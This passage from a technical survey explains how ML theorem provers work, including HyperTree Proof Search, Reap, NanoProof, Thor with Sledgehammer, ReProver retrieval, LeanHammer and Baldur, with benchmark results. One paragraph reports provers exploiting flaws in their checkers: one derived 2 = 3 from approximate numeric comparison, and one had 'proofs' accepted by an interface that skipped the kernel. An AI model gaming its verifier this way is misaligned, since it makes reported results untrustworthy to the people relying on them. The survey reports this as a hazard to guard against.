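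$$\text{PUCT}(g) = \arg\max_t \left[\, Q(g,t) + c \cdot P(t \mid g) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{t'} N(g,t')}}{1 + N(g,t)} \,\right]$$

Here P(t | g) is the probability that the step generator gives to the tactic, and c is a constant that balances the two terms. The second term is large for tactics that have a high P but that the search has rarely tried. An untried tactic starts with a Q of 0.5, and a tactic that solves the goal has a Q of 1. Lample and colleagues draw c at random between 0.01 and 100 for each attempt. When c is low, the search relies almost entirely on recorded values, and when c is high, it mostly follows the model's probabilities.

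Selection produces a complete plan, meaning that proving all the open goals at its edge would prove the theorem. Best-first search does not select such plans, and it can jump between partial proofs and leave each unfinished.

If a tactic leads back to a goal above it in the same plan during selection, the program deletes the tactic and restarts the selection, which may rule out some valid proofs. The program also selects several plans before it calls the model, so that the hardware can process more goals together. To avoid selecting the same plan repeatedly before results come back, it adds provisional visits to the tactics it has just chosen, which lowers their scores.

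**Expansion.** The model samples tactics for each open goal in the plan, and the proof assistant runs them. The program adds an edge for every tactic that works.

**Back-propagation.** Each newly expanded goal gets a value v. It is 1 if the goal is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and otherwise an estimate between 0 and 1 from the value model. The program then works back toward the theorem. The value of a goal is the product of the values of the goals that its chosen tactic t leaves:

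$$v(g) = \prod_{g' \in \text{children}(g,t)} v(g')$$

It adds v(g) to W(g, t) and 1 to N(g, t) for every tactic in the plan.

Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem g and three tactics. Earlier rounds have tried t₀ and t₁ once each, with values of 0.3 and 0.5, and have not tried t₂. The search selects t₁, which leaves the goals g₀ and g₁. The tactic chosen for g₀ leaves g₂ and g₃, and the one chosen for g₁ leaves g₄. The model then expands g₂, g₃ and g₄. One of its tactics closes g₂, so g₂ has a value of 1, and the value model gives g₃ a value of 0.1 and g₄ a value of 0.4. Working back:

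- v(g₀) = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- v(g₁) = 0.4
- v(g) = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

The total for t₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.54 and its visit count from 1 to 2, so its average falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

To see what the search does next, suppose that c is 1 and that the model gave the three tactics probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. (The original example does not include these numbers.) The PUCT scores are then:

| Tactic | Q before | Score before | Q after | Score after |
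|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| t₁ | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| t₂ | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

One discouraging result is enough to send the search to t₂, the tactic the model considered least probable.

GPT-f's learned value, in contrast, multiplies only the estimates of goals that come from the same step. g₄ is the only goal from its step, so it would enter the queue at 0.4, ahead of the goal reached through t₀ at 0.3. But proving g₄ helps only if g₃ also has a proof, and the value of the whole plan is 0.04.

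### Are the goals independent?

Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity that the goals are independent. Without that assumption, the product of the values may not equal the probability that all the goals can be proved. The authors do remove the clearest kind of dependence by keeping Lean goals that share a metavariable in the same node.

The chances of proving different goals can be correlated even if the goals share no metavariable. In *NanoProof*, an example theorem states that n · m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, and one way to begin is to split into cases for n and m, which leaves four goals. If the value model gives each goal 0.8, the product is 0.41, but if one line of algebra proves all four, the real chance is close to 0.8. In general, the probability of proving several goals can be as high as that of proving the hardest one, so the product can make a tactic that splits a goal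 into many similar cases look much worse than it is. The product is also too low when the same goal appears in two branches of a plan, because the formula counts the goal's value twice although the search needs to prove it only once.

The error shrinks as the search goes on, because solved goals have a value of 1 and no longer lower the product. How much it harms the search is unknown, because Lample and colleagues' experiments on parts of their method did not include a different rule for combining values.

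### What the search adds without further training

Lample and colleagues first tested the search with a model trained only on human proofs and the usual pre-training text. In 32 attempts per theorem, it proved 65.4% of the validation theorems from Metamath's library and 61.2% of the test theorems. GPT-f had reached 56.5% and 56.2%, and it had already gone through two rounds of practice on its own searches. The two provers differed in several other ways:

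| | GPT-f | HyperTree Proof Search |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 600 million |
| Training on its own proofs | two rounds | none |
| Expansions per attempt | up to 256 | up to 10,000 |
| Samples per expansion | 32 | 8, 16, 32 or 48 |
| Validation theorems proved | 56.5% | 65.4% |
| Test theorems proved | 56.2% | 61.2% |

HyperTree Proof Search used a smaller model than GPT-f but a far larger search budget. With 10,000 expansions and an average of 26 samples per expansion, one attempt can propose about 260,000 steps, 32 times as many as a GPT-f attempt. Polu and Sutskever gained almost nothing when they doubled GPT-f's search from 128 to 256 expansions, so extra expansions may do little for a best-first search. But nobody has published a GPT-f run with 10,000 expansions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in results is due to the method and how much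 to the budget.

The test theorems also differed. Rute (2022), in *Paper*, a discussion thread on the Lean community's chat server, pointed out that Polu and Sutskever had picked theirs at random, while Lample and colleagues used only theorems that no other proof in the library cites. Such theorems may be harder, because many are recent and the training proofs do not use them, or easier, because Metamath's users split long arguments into lemmas and the final theorem often just combines them. One of the HyperTree paper's authors replied that early experiments had shown no difference between the two ways of choosing test theorems, though the team had not repeated the check with the final system.

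The value model is unlikely to explain the lead over GPT-f. According to the description of the training, the value model was not trained until the prover began learning from its own searches, so it apparently gave the search no useful estimates in this first test. The search still had the models' probabilities, the visit counts and the record of which goals were solved or invalid. At most, the figures show that a search of this kind, with a large budget, can beat a trained GPT-f. The lead on the test theorems is five percentage points, or about 50 theorems.

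Each of the 32 attempts draws new search settings, so they are not simple repetitions. Even so, Rute was surprised that many fresh starts do better than one much longer search, and took this as a sign that researchers do not yet understand how these provers explore.

### What the value model adds

To measure the value model's effect, Lample and colleagues trained versions of the prover on its own searches, using fewer machines than in their main runs. One version had no value model and counted every open goal as 0.5. Another learned from GPT-f's kind of target, which is 1 for a goal that the search solved and 0 for every other goal. The standard version's target is 1 for a solved goal, 0 for an invalid goal, and the average Q of the best tactic for a goal that the search visited often without solving it or finding it invalid.

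| | Soft target | 0-or-1 target | No value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath validation, 8 attempts | 68.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Metamath test, 8 attempts | 57.4% | 57.4% | 52.2% |
| Equations identities, proved at least once in training | 78.1% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

On the Metamath test theorems, the value model adds 5.2 points with either target. In Equations, the small environment for mathematical identities, it adds 12.5 points, or 20 of the 160 identities, with the better target. With the 0-or-1 target, the prover proves four fewer identities than with no value model. Lample and colleagues conclude that the 0-or-1 target is too pessimistic because it marks every unfinished goal as a failure. The 24-identity gap between the two targets fits that explanation, but the four-identity gap is small, and they ran each evaluation only once.

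Without a value model, the search still has some guidance. It counts every open goal as 0.5, so a plan with two open goals has a value of 0.25 and a plan with five has a value of 0.03, and the search favors plans with fewer open goals. The trained value model therefore has to improve on counting open goals, which is already a fairly good rule. These provers were also learning from their own proofs while they searched. A better search gives the prover better proofs to train on, so part of the value model's measured gain may come from the training.

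The value model may help more in Equations because proofs there are long. The rules are so elementary that the prover's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) had 353 steps, though a later search reduced it to 69. A GPT-f search with 256 expansions could not have produced the 353-step proof. With further training, which a later section covers, the prover solved most of the identities, and its scores on Metamath and miniF2F also rose.

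### NanoProof and Reap

Two open provers from 2026 use tree search in Lean 4, and both follow AlphaProof more closely than HyperTree Proof Search. Their trees have OR nodes, where one working tactic is enough, and AND nodes, where the search must prove every goal.

Wang and colleagues, who built Reap, train their model to estimate how many more tactics a state needs instead of the probability of proving it. If a tactic leaves two goals that need an estimated three and eight steps, the AND node takes the larger number, eight. This avoids assuming that the goals are independent, because the length of the longest branch doesn't depend on whether the goals are related. But the rule ignores the number of goals, so a tactic that leaves five goals of eight steps each gets the same value as one that leaves a single such goal.

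Reap's version of PUCT replaces Q with 0.99 raised to the number of remaining steps, so a tactic that leaves ten steps scores 0.90 and one that leaves thirty scores 0.74. Each simulation follows a single path. At an AND node, it first visits untried goals, then favors the one that looks hardest. This is close to the two-player game that Lample and colleagues decided against. The node still counts as solved only when every goal has a proof, so neglecting a goal can waste time but cannot produce a false result.

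Reap can also return to a goal for more tactics, whereas HyperTree Proof Search samples once and then works with what it has. The rule allows a new batch of tactics at a state when

$$M \le 0.05 \cdot N^{0.6},$$

where M is the number of batches so far and N is the number of visits. Each batch has six tactics. The second comes after about 150 visits and the third after about 470, so only states that the search keeps coming back to get a wider choice. *Aristotle*, whose search also uses a learned value, samples in a similar way, and it gives the model the earlier steps of the proof and, if there is one, a proof in ordinary language.

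*NanoProof* tests how far this kind of search can go with little computing power. Its 1-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch. The main training took 16 hours on four GPUs, and practice on its own proofs took another 45 hours on four accelerators. The model proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems in 16 attempts of 512 simulations each. HyperTree Proof Search had reached 41.0% in 64 attempts, using roughly 90 times as much computation, by NanoProof's estimate. That ratio is rough because the older prover worked in Lean 3 and the estimate leaves out the computation used to produce the 97,000 translated problems that NanoProof practiced on.

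NanoProof's developers had the resources to test only one search technique by itself, a limit on how many sampled tactics may begin with the same token. In a typical run, 32% of goals had fewer tactics to choose from because the model had sampled the same one several times. The limit raised the validation score by 2.0 points when the search had only 16 simulations. The search also rejects any tactic that leads back to a goal already on its path, which removed 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted.

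Both searches have also exposed faults in the software that checks their proofs. NanoProof found "proofs" of 12 miniF2F validation problems that an older version of its Lean interface accepted because the interface did not call the kernel. An early version of Equations compared numbers approximately, and the model learned to prove anything in it. For example, it derived 2 = 3 by applying the exponential function to both sides until the computer rounded both results to 0. A search that tries thousands of steps is likely to find any flaw that makes goals easy to close, so final proofs need a separate check, which NanoProof and Reap both run.

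Reap's 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1, solved 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems. Wang and colleagues list whole-proof models that reached 86.1% with 4 billion parameters, 84.6% with 8 billion, and 76.6% with 1.7 billion. All of these models had 32 attempts, but an attempt at writing a whole proof and a search of 8,192 simulations take different amounts of compute. Agents built on large general-purpose models now solve the entire benchmark, so neither of the two open provers is near the top.

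The size of Reap's trees is better evidence on whether searching helps. On 151 problems that Reaper-1 could solve both before and after it practiced on its own proofs, the median successful tree shrank from 901 nodes to 3, and about half of the proofs after practice were a single step. This left hardly any search to guide on most of these problems. However, the median time Lean took to check a tactic rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds, and the total checking time for the benchmark rose from 699 to 805 hours.

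Tree search may still be useful. The trees were large before practice, and Reaper-1 learned from proofs that the searches found. *NanoProof* leaves open whether a small model with a search can match a large language model when both use the same amount of computation, and whether plain best-first search, which succeeded in BFS-Prover, would also work in a prover that splits its states into separate goals. Nobody has directly compared the kinds of search using the same model and the same amount of computation.

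In Reap, the selection of library premises mattered more than the tree's value estimates, whose removal reduced the number of problems solved by only two. A separate model with 8 billion parameters picks eight premises for each state. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with simple rule-based selectors, Reap solved 185 problems with one and 165 with the other, instead of 195. The replacements probably looked somewhat worse than they are because Reaper-1 had trained with the original selector.

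## Finding the right lemma with hammers and retrieval

Language models are much worse at citing lemmas than at writing the rest of a proof step. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, steps that named a premise advanced the proof 1.9% of the time, and other steps 28.2%. A model can cite a lemma only if it remembers the name from training or finds it in the prompt, and libraries are too large for either to work reliably. Mathlib alone now holds more than 400,000 theorems and definitions, according to *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Automated tools often consider about 300 premises for a goal, and even these, with their definitions, can run well past 10,000 characters, more than a standard model could take as input in 2022.

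Thor uses Isabelle's hammer to choose premises. ReProver searches the library before each step and adds the premises most likely to be useful to the model's prompt.

### How Sledgehammer closes a goal

Sledgehammer needs only an open goal, with no hints about which lemmas might help. It works in four stages:

1. It picks several hundred facts from the library that might be relevant. One of its filters, MePo, uses no machine learning and compares the symbols in the goal with those in each fact.
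2. It translates the goal and these facts into a format that external provers can read. Many of those provers accept only first-order logic, which is more restricted than Isabelle's own language.
3. It runs the external provers. Thor used five of them (E, SPASS, Vampire, Z3 and CVC4), with a limit of 30 seconds.
4. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts the proof used and rebuilds it from those facts inside Isabelle, where the kernel checks it.

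Isabelle therefore doesn't have to trust the external provers, which mainly serve to reduce hundreds of candidate facts to the few that matter.

In the proof that √2 is irrational, for example, the user has shown that 2b² = a² and next claims that a is even. Sledgehammer supplies this justification:

```
by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)
```

The command `smt` rebuilds a proof found by Z3. The two facts are the condition for a power to be even and the form 2k + 1 for an odd number. Both are elementary, but a person or a model writing this line by hand would have to know their names.

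### Thor's hammer token

Jiang and colleagues taught a language model when to call Sledgehammer by editing its training data. For each step in the human proofs, they checked whether Sledgehammer could prove it. If it could, they kept the proof state as the input and replaced the step with a special token that stands for a hammer call. They left the other steps unchanged. In the √2 proof, the model learns to output this token for the claim that a is even, and never sees the names `even_power` and `oddE` there.

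Running the hammer on every step takes an estimated 7,400 CPU hours for a year's additions to the Archive of Formal Proofs, but it only has to be done once. In Isabelle, a text search can find many of the steps to replace without running the hammer, because the commands `metis`, `meson` and `smt` in a finished proof almost always come from Sledgehammer.

The program runs Sledgehammer whenever the model writes the token that calls it. The rest of the proof search works as in GPT-f, with best-first search over steps the model generates. The model has to call Sledgehammer selectively, because a proof attempt lasts at most 500 seconds and a failed call can take 30. If the calls ran one after another, about 16 such failures would use up the whole attempt.

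On 3,000 test theorems from the PISA dataset, the results were:

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone, 120 seconds | 25.7% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% |
| Either of the two | 48.8% |
| Thor | 57.0% |

Thor beats the combined total because neither the language model nor Sledgehammer has to prove a whole theorem. For example, only Thor proved that deleting the largest node of a non-empty weight-balanced tree reduces the tree's size by one. It began with induction following the definition of the deletion function, simplified the resulting cases, and had Sledgehammer finish one of them with a lemma about rotating trees. Sledgehammer could hardly have started this proof because the external provers it calls are poor at induction. The model could start it but, without Sledgehammer, would have had to recall the lemma's name.

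The gap of 8.2 percentage points is about 246 theorems. Some of it may be luck, since sampling is random and a second run of the model alone would also have proved some theorems that the first run missed. But premises seem to be the main reason, because Thor and the plain model found similar numbers of proofs that use no premise or one, while Thor found several times as many that use two or more.

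Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving the human steps in the training data and running Sledgehammer whenever the model wrote one of its commands. This version proved 55.4%, only 1.6 points less than Thor. It had to learn which premises to cite as well as when to cite them, and the extra task was apparently a distraction, because the hammer ignores the model's choice. Thor lost more, 3.4 points, without the previous step in its prompt.

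Thor's advantage was smaller on the competition problems of miniF2F. It proved 29.9% of the test problems, compared with 24.2% for the model alone and 27.5% for the model and Sledgehammer run separately, counting problems that either one proved. Thor's lead over that combined total is about six problems. The advantage may be smaller because competition problems usually depend less on a large library.

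### ReProver's retriever

Lean had no general hammer in 2023, and Yang and colleagues used retrieval instead in ReProver. Their example is the theorem that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. After splitting into cases and unfolding a definition, the proof needs the fact that n leaves remainder 0 when divided by n. This fact is in another Mathlib file, under the name `mod_self`. A model without retrieval can write `rewrite mod_self` only if it learned the name in training.

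To train a retriever, Yang and colleagues needed a record of which premises each tactic uses, and this isn't clear from Lean's source files. The short name `mod_self` could refer to several lemmas, and Lean uses the context to determine that it means `nat.mod_self`. They modified Lean to record which premise each name refers to. The resulting dataset covers 130,262 premises and 217,776 tactics, and 59% of the tactics use at least one premise.

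The retriever is a neural network f that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers. It processes the proof state s and every premise p in the same way, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(s,p) = \frac{f(s)^{\top} f(p)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert \, \lVert f(p)\rVert}$$

The retriever returns the 100 premises with the highest similarity. The program can compute the premises' vectors once and store them, so each new state takes only one pass through the network.

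Training pushes the similarity toward 1 for a state and a premise that the next human tactic uses, and toward 0 for other pairs. With $l_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \bigl(l_{ij} - \text{sim}(s_i,p_j)\bigr)^2.$$

Each state comes with one correct premise and three wrong ones. The network compares each state with its own four premises and those of the other seven states in its batch, 32 in total.

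At first Yang and colleagues trained the retriever with wrong premises picked at random. The retriever often confused the right premise with others from the same file, which tend to concern the same topic, so they began to draw one of the three wrong premises from that file. They also limited the retriever to the premises that Lean would allow where the theorem appears in the library, on average about a quarter of the total.

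Both changes helped. The table gives recall at 10, the share of the premises in the human-written tactic that appear among the first ten results. In the novel-premises split, the harder one, every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

| Retriever | Random split | Novel-premises split |
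|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| ReProver's retriever | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| The same, searching all premises | 36.2% | 23.1% |
| The same, without wrong premises from the same file | 33.1% | 25.7% |

A second network, the byte-level model ByT5 with 299 million parameters, takes the state and the retrieved premises as input and generates the tactic. Only 10 to 15 premises fit in the input. During training, Yang and colleagues dropped retrieved premises at random, half of them on average, so the model couldn't depend on them entirely. The model can use a premise from its input or one it learned in training. Training both networks took 120 GPU hours, compared with more than 1,000 for earlier provers.

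Each prover had one ten-minute attempt at each of 2,000 test theorems. The tactic `tidy`, which tries fixed heuristics without a model, served as a baseline.

| Prover | Random split | Novel-premises split |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval helped the model prove 72 more theorems on the random split and 62 more on the other. These are improvements of 8% and 13% over the model without retrieval, so retrieval helped somewhat more where memory was less useful. Yang and colleagues found similar gains, about four percentage points on each split, when they repeated the experiment in Lean 4. The gains are modest, possibly because the first ten results contain only 38% of the premises a tactic needs, so the model often lacks premises it could use.

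Some proofs did depend on retrieval. ReProver proved 48 of ProofNet's undergraduate exercises, including three that the version without retrieval could not prove. One is the parallelogram law, ‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖² = 2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖². ReProver rewrote the left side with two retrieved lemmas that expand the squares, and the tactic `ring` finished the algebra.

### What random splits measure

Library authors often write several nearly identical lemmas in a row. Mathlib's file on quaternions, a four-dimensional number system, has two lemmas about conjugates, written here with a bar: the conjugate of $\bar a b$ is $\bar b a$, and the conjugate of $a \bar b$ is $b \bar a$. Their human proofs are identical, character for character:

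```
rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]
```

If two lemmas have similar proofs and a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can prove the second by repeating what it memorized from the first. Yang and colleagues concluded that random splits had made earlier provers look better than they were. GPT-f and PACT both used random splits.

The novel-premises split prevents this shortcut. If one of the two lemmas is in the training set, the premises `conj_mul` and `conj_conj` are no longer new, so the other lemma cannot qualify for the test set through them.

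ReProver's score on the new split is about half its score on the random one, but memorization cannot account for all of that drop. The tactic `tidy` doesn't learn from training data, and its score fell even more steeply, from 23.8% to 5.3%, so the new test theorems must be harder. One reason is that every one of them has a human proof that cites a premise, whereas a random sample includes theorems that need none. Together, the two splits show that memorization is possible and that scores fall without it, but not how much of the fall is due to memorization and how much to difficulty.

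The model without retrieval still proved 23.2% of theorems whose human proofs use a premise it had never seen in a training proof. It can sometimes find a different proof. Yang and colleagues also count definitions as premises, and the name of a definition often appears in the goal, where the model can copy it.

### A hammer for Lean

Thor's method requires a hammer, so for years it could not be used in Lean. Lean is harder to translate for external provers than Isabelle because its types can depend on values, as in the type of lists of length n. Before 2025, the only hammer for such a language was Rocq's. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presented LeanHammer, the first general hammer for Lean.

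They illustrate it with a theorem about greatest common divisors: y equals gcd(x, y), up to a factor that has an inverse, exactly when y divides x. LeanHammer proves it as follows:

1. A neural network called LeanPremise picks 32 premises for the goal, in order of similarity.
2. Aesop, an existing search tactic in Lean, splits the "exactly when" into its two directions.
3. For the first direction, a program called Lean-auto translates the goal and the top 16 premises into higher-order logic, and the external prover Zipperposition finds a proof that needs only two of them.
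4. Duper, a weaker prover written in Lean, proves the goal again from those two premises and produces a proof that the kernel can check.
5. For the second direction, the top 16 premises are not enough. Aesop applies the 18th, which says that two elements that divide each other are equal up to an invertible factor. This leaves two goals. Zipperposition and Duper close one, and a single lemma closes the other.

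LeanPremise compares vectors as ReProver's retriever does, but it is trained on different data. ReProver's retriever helps write the next tactic, so it learns from the premises written in that tactic. A hammer has to finish the goal, so Zhu and colleagues paired each proof state, including those in the middle of a proof, with all the premises used to prove the whole theorem. In early experiments, pairing a state with only the premises that closed it gave worse results. Zhu and colleagues also included premises that tactics such as `simp` use without naming them, and used proofs written directly as terms. The resulting dataset has 5.8 million pairs of a state and a premise.

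They tested the hammer on 500 held-out theorems from mathlib with several sources of premises:

| Source of premises | Recall at 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver's retriever, retrained | 38.7% | 12.0% |
| MePo, the filter from Isabelle | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 30.1% |
| The premises in the human proof | not applicable | 41.0% |

LeanHammer did worse with ReProver's premises than with none, probably because unhelpful premises gave it more possibilities to try and it ran out of time on theorems it could otherwise prove. The comparison also puts ReProver at a disadvantage, because its retriever was built for another task.

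In the last row, the hammer had the premises from the human proofs and still failed on 59% of the theorems. Zhu and colleagues traced the causes in a simpler version without Aesop, again with those premises. Lean-auto could not translate the problem in 21.7% of cases, and Zipperposition found no proof in 43.6%, sometimes because the theorem needed induction or arithmetic. Rebuilding the proof in Lean failed in only 1.6%. Nearly all the theorems LeanHammer proved have human proofs of one or two lines.

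Because the 500 theorems came from a random split, near-duplicates could have helped LeanPremise too. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran it on six Lean projects outside mathlib, where it proved 20.7% of theorems on average, compared with 14.9% without premises and 26.1% with the premises from the human proofs. LeanPremise thus reached 79% of the rate achieved with the human proofs' premises, against 73% in mathlib, which suggests that it also selects useful premises in unfamiliar material. It can also use lemmas that the user has just written, because it computes their vectors on the spot.

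### What each method leaves to the model

A hammer that fails to close the goal returns nothing useful, so the model can't tell whether the goal was false, the premises were wrong, the translation lost something or the time ran out. Even a successful call reveals little about the argument, since a line such as `by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)` lists facts without showing how they fit together. But a hammer can carry out many small deductions that the model would otherwise have to write correctly one by one, so it is well suited to filling the gaps in proof sketches, which the next section covers.

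Retrieval works for any goal that can be written as text, including those that no translator can handle. It can also suggest a lemma for the middle of a long argument, where a hammer could not finish the proof. However, the model still has to use the lemma in a correct tactic, for example by choosing the direction of a rewrite or supplying a missing term.

Thor's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of its language model alone, while retrieval raised ReProver's by fewer than four. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments used different proof assistants, libraries and models. Thor's hammer also contributed five external provers with their own computing time, whereas ReProver's retriever contributed only text. LeanHammer combines the two methods by using retrieval to choose the hammer's premises. Zhu and colleagues tested it by itself, so how much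 it helps a language model that calls it as a tactic has yet to be measured.

### Premises for a whole theorem

Both ReProver and LeanPremise look for premises that resemble the current goal, but sometimes the useful lemma looks nothing like it. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible over the integers for every prime p, which means that it does not factor into simpler polynomials. The textbook proof changes variables and applies Eisenstein's criterion, a general test for irreducibility. The short Lean proof uses the fact that the quotient is a cyclotomic polynomial and applies mathlib's theorem that all cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible. This proof needs three lemmas from distant parts of the library, and the term "cyclotomic" does not appear in the problem statement.

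LeanSearch v2 starts from a plan for the proof instead of the goal. A language model writes an outline in words, with a search query for each step. The search engine runs every query, and a second model discards irrelevant results and may keep none. A third call judges whether the library supports the whole plan. If it does not, the first model revises the outline, up to three times, using feedback about which steps failed.

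Gao and colleagues tested this on 69 theorems from recent additions to mathlib, with the needed premises sorted into groups of interchangeable lemmas. In its first ten results, LeanSearch v2 found 46.1% of the groups, compared with 38.0% for the next best system, 5.5% for ReProver's retriever and 4.8% for LeanPremise. The last two are designed to choose premises for one proof state at a time, but here they had to work from the theorem's opening state, and Gao and colleagues attribute their low scores to this mismatch.

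### Search as a tool

In 2025 and 2026, many provers were agents that could search Mathlib while writing a proof. Mathlib's search engines accept questions in ordinary language, and several compare vectors much as ReProver does. Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) trained theirs, *Lean Finder*, on questions modeled on discussions among Lean users.

Two experiments tested whether such tools help to prove theorems, both on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems. Gao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simple loop that allowed eight rounds of correction. Lu, Liu and colleagues gave the tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer Sonnet 5, and averaged three runs.

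| Search tool | Sonnet 4.5 in a simple loop | Claude Code with Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 34.0% |
| LeanExplore | not tested | 27.3% |
| Lean Finder | 12% | 30.7% |
| LeanSearch v2, plain search | 14% | 36.0% |
| LeanSearch v2, planned search | 20% | not tested |
| Lean Finder V2 | not tested | 39.3% |

Lean Finder tripled the score of the weaker system and lowered that of the stronger one. Sonnet 5 already knows many of mathlib's names from training, and Claude Code can search the library's files for exact text. Lu, Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed budget, since reading poor search results leaves less of it for the proof. Scores varied by only about one point between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

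Planned search leads plain search by six problems in the first column. It also has the advantage of supplying premises before the first attempt, while plain search starts only after a failure. The two columns cannot show how much search would help at equal model strength. Still, the best tool added 16 points in the first experiment and about five in the second.

Lean Finder V2 improves on earlier search engines mainly by handling short, vague queries. Queries from people and agents are typically 15 or 16 tokens long, while the descriptions that earlier engines learned from are typically 82. For example, mathlib has a lemma that every constant function is even, meaning f(−x) = f(x). Searching with a full description of the lemma ranks it first, but the query "constant function invariant under input negation" ranks it seventh because it leaves out the word "even".

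Few real queries have a known right answer, so Lu, Liu and colleagues trained a second model to write short queries for given lemmas. The model is rewarded when the search engine ranks the lemma between 6th and 100th, so queries that the engine answers easily earn no reward. Queries that a separate model judges not to match the lemma also earn none. The researchers then trained the search engine on the generated queries and repeated the process once. On 810 short queries written by people, the right lemma appeared among the first ten results 89.3% of the time, up from 76.0% before this training. LeanSearch v2 reached 78.0%, and Claude Code searching the documentation by itself reached 74.7%.

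Library search may matter most in abstract areas where proofs depend heavily on existing definitions. *LeanCat* (2025) is a set of problems in category theory, the study of structures and the maps between them. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro solved 7.5% of the medium problems without library search and 17.5% with it. The agent solved some of the hardest problems only when it could search.

Better search can also make proofs cheaper. In an example from *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, an agent with graph-based library search solved a FATE-H problem about the heights of prime ideals in 7 rounds for $3.24, compared with 21 rounds and $10.82 for the alternative. The paper presents this as an illustrative case, so it is weak evidence of the average saving.

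All of these tools find only what someone has already formalized. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for 9.2 million theorems stated in ordinary mathematical language, taken from arXiv and seven other sources. Agents can query it directly, and its results can suggest a route to a proof. But a Lean proof cannot rely on a citation to a paper, so unless the library already has the theorem, the prover must formalize and prove it.

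## Writing whole proofs and sketches, and repairing them

GPT-f, Thor and ReProver call their model once for every goal or state they expand, while Baldur, an Isabelle prover built by First and colleagues, calls its model once for each proof it tries. The model receives a theorem's statement and writes a complete proof, which Isabelle checks only when the model has finished, so Baldur has no search tree or queue and never chooses which goal to work on next. If a proof fails, Baldur tries another, usually up to 16 or 64 in total.

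### One call per proof

Much of the saving comes from processing fewer prompt tokens. A step-by-step prover sends the model a new prompt for every expansion, and the model has to process each prompt before it writes anything. Suppose a proof has 20 steps of 20 tokens each, and the model needs 1,500 tokens of background. Writing the proof step by step, even with no failed steps, means processing 30,000 tokens to write 400. A model that writes the whole proof processes the 1,500 tokens once, and all 64 samples can share the result. A server could also store the processed background between steps, as First and colleagues acknowledge, but that makes the system more complicated.

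Generating whole proofs also makes it easier to use hardware efficiently, because the model and the proof assistant no longer have to wait for each other. Baldur can generate proofs in large batches and check them later on cheap machines. Sampling 64 proofs of a theorem took about 35 seconds on an eight-core TPU, one of Google's AI chips, compared with 216 seconds for a search with the plain language model from the Thor experiments, though that model had about 700 million parameters and Baldur's had 8 billion. The comparison leaves out the time Isabelle spends checking.

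The drawback of generating a whole proof at once is that the model doesn't receive the proof state after each step. After an induction, a step-by-step prover gives the model the resulting cases and their hypotheses, whereas Baldur's model has to infer them from the text it has written so far. First and colleagues also left proof states out of the training data, although these make up most of the text in step-by-step datasets. They argue that this does less harm in Isabelle than it would in Rocq, because Isabelle proofs include many of their intermediate claims.

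A whole proof also fails if any one step is wrong. If a model independently gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets a ten-step proof right only about 35% of the time. A step-by-step search could keep the good steps and sample only the bad one again.

Baldur partly avoids this problem by writing short proofs. The theorem `fun_sum_commute`, from a library about polynomials, says that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum gives the sum of the f-values. The human proof has separate cases for finite and infinite sets and uses induction for the finite case. Baldur wrote this instead:

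```
by (induct A rule: infinite_finite_induct)
   (simp_all add: assms)
```

The named rule covers both cases, and Isabelle's simplifier proves them. Sledgehammer can't prove the theorem with its default settings because the proof needs induction.

### Learning to repair

In another attempt at the same theorem, Baldur started with `proof (induct A)` without naming an induction rule. Isabelle could not determine which rule to use for an arbitrary set and returned an error for line 1. Baldur has a second model for such cases, which receives the statement, the failed proof and the error message, and writes a new proof.

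To train the repair model, First and colleagues had the generation model write one proof of every training theorem at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable token. They ran these proofs in Isabelle and kept the failures with their error messages. Each failure became a training example, with the human proof as the correct answer. The human proof may look nothing like the failed one, so the model mostly learns to write a new proof using the failed attempt as a hint, rather than to fix a particular line. It also gets little practice with late errors, since Isabelle reports the first error, which is typically in the opening lines.

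The table shows the share of 6,336 Isabelle theorems that each version proved. Context means the part of the file just before the theorem, up to 50 statements with their proofs.

| Version of Baldur | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| The same, with repair | 36.3% | not tested |
| 8 billion parameters, with context | 40.9% | 47.5% |
| 62 billion parameters, with context | 42.2% | 47.9% |

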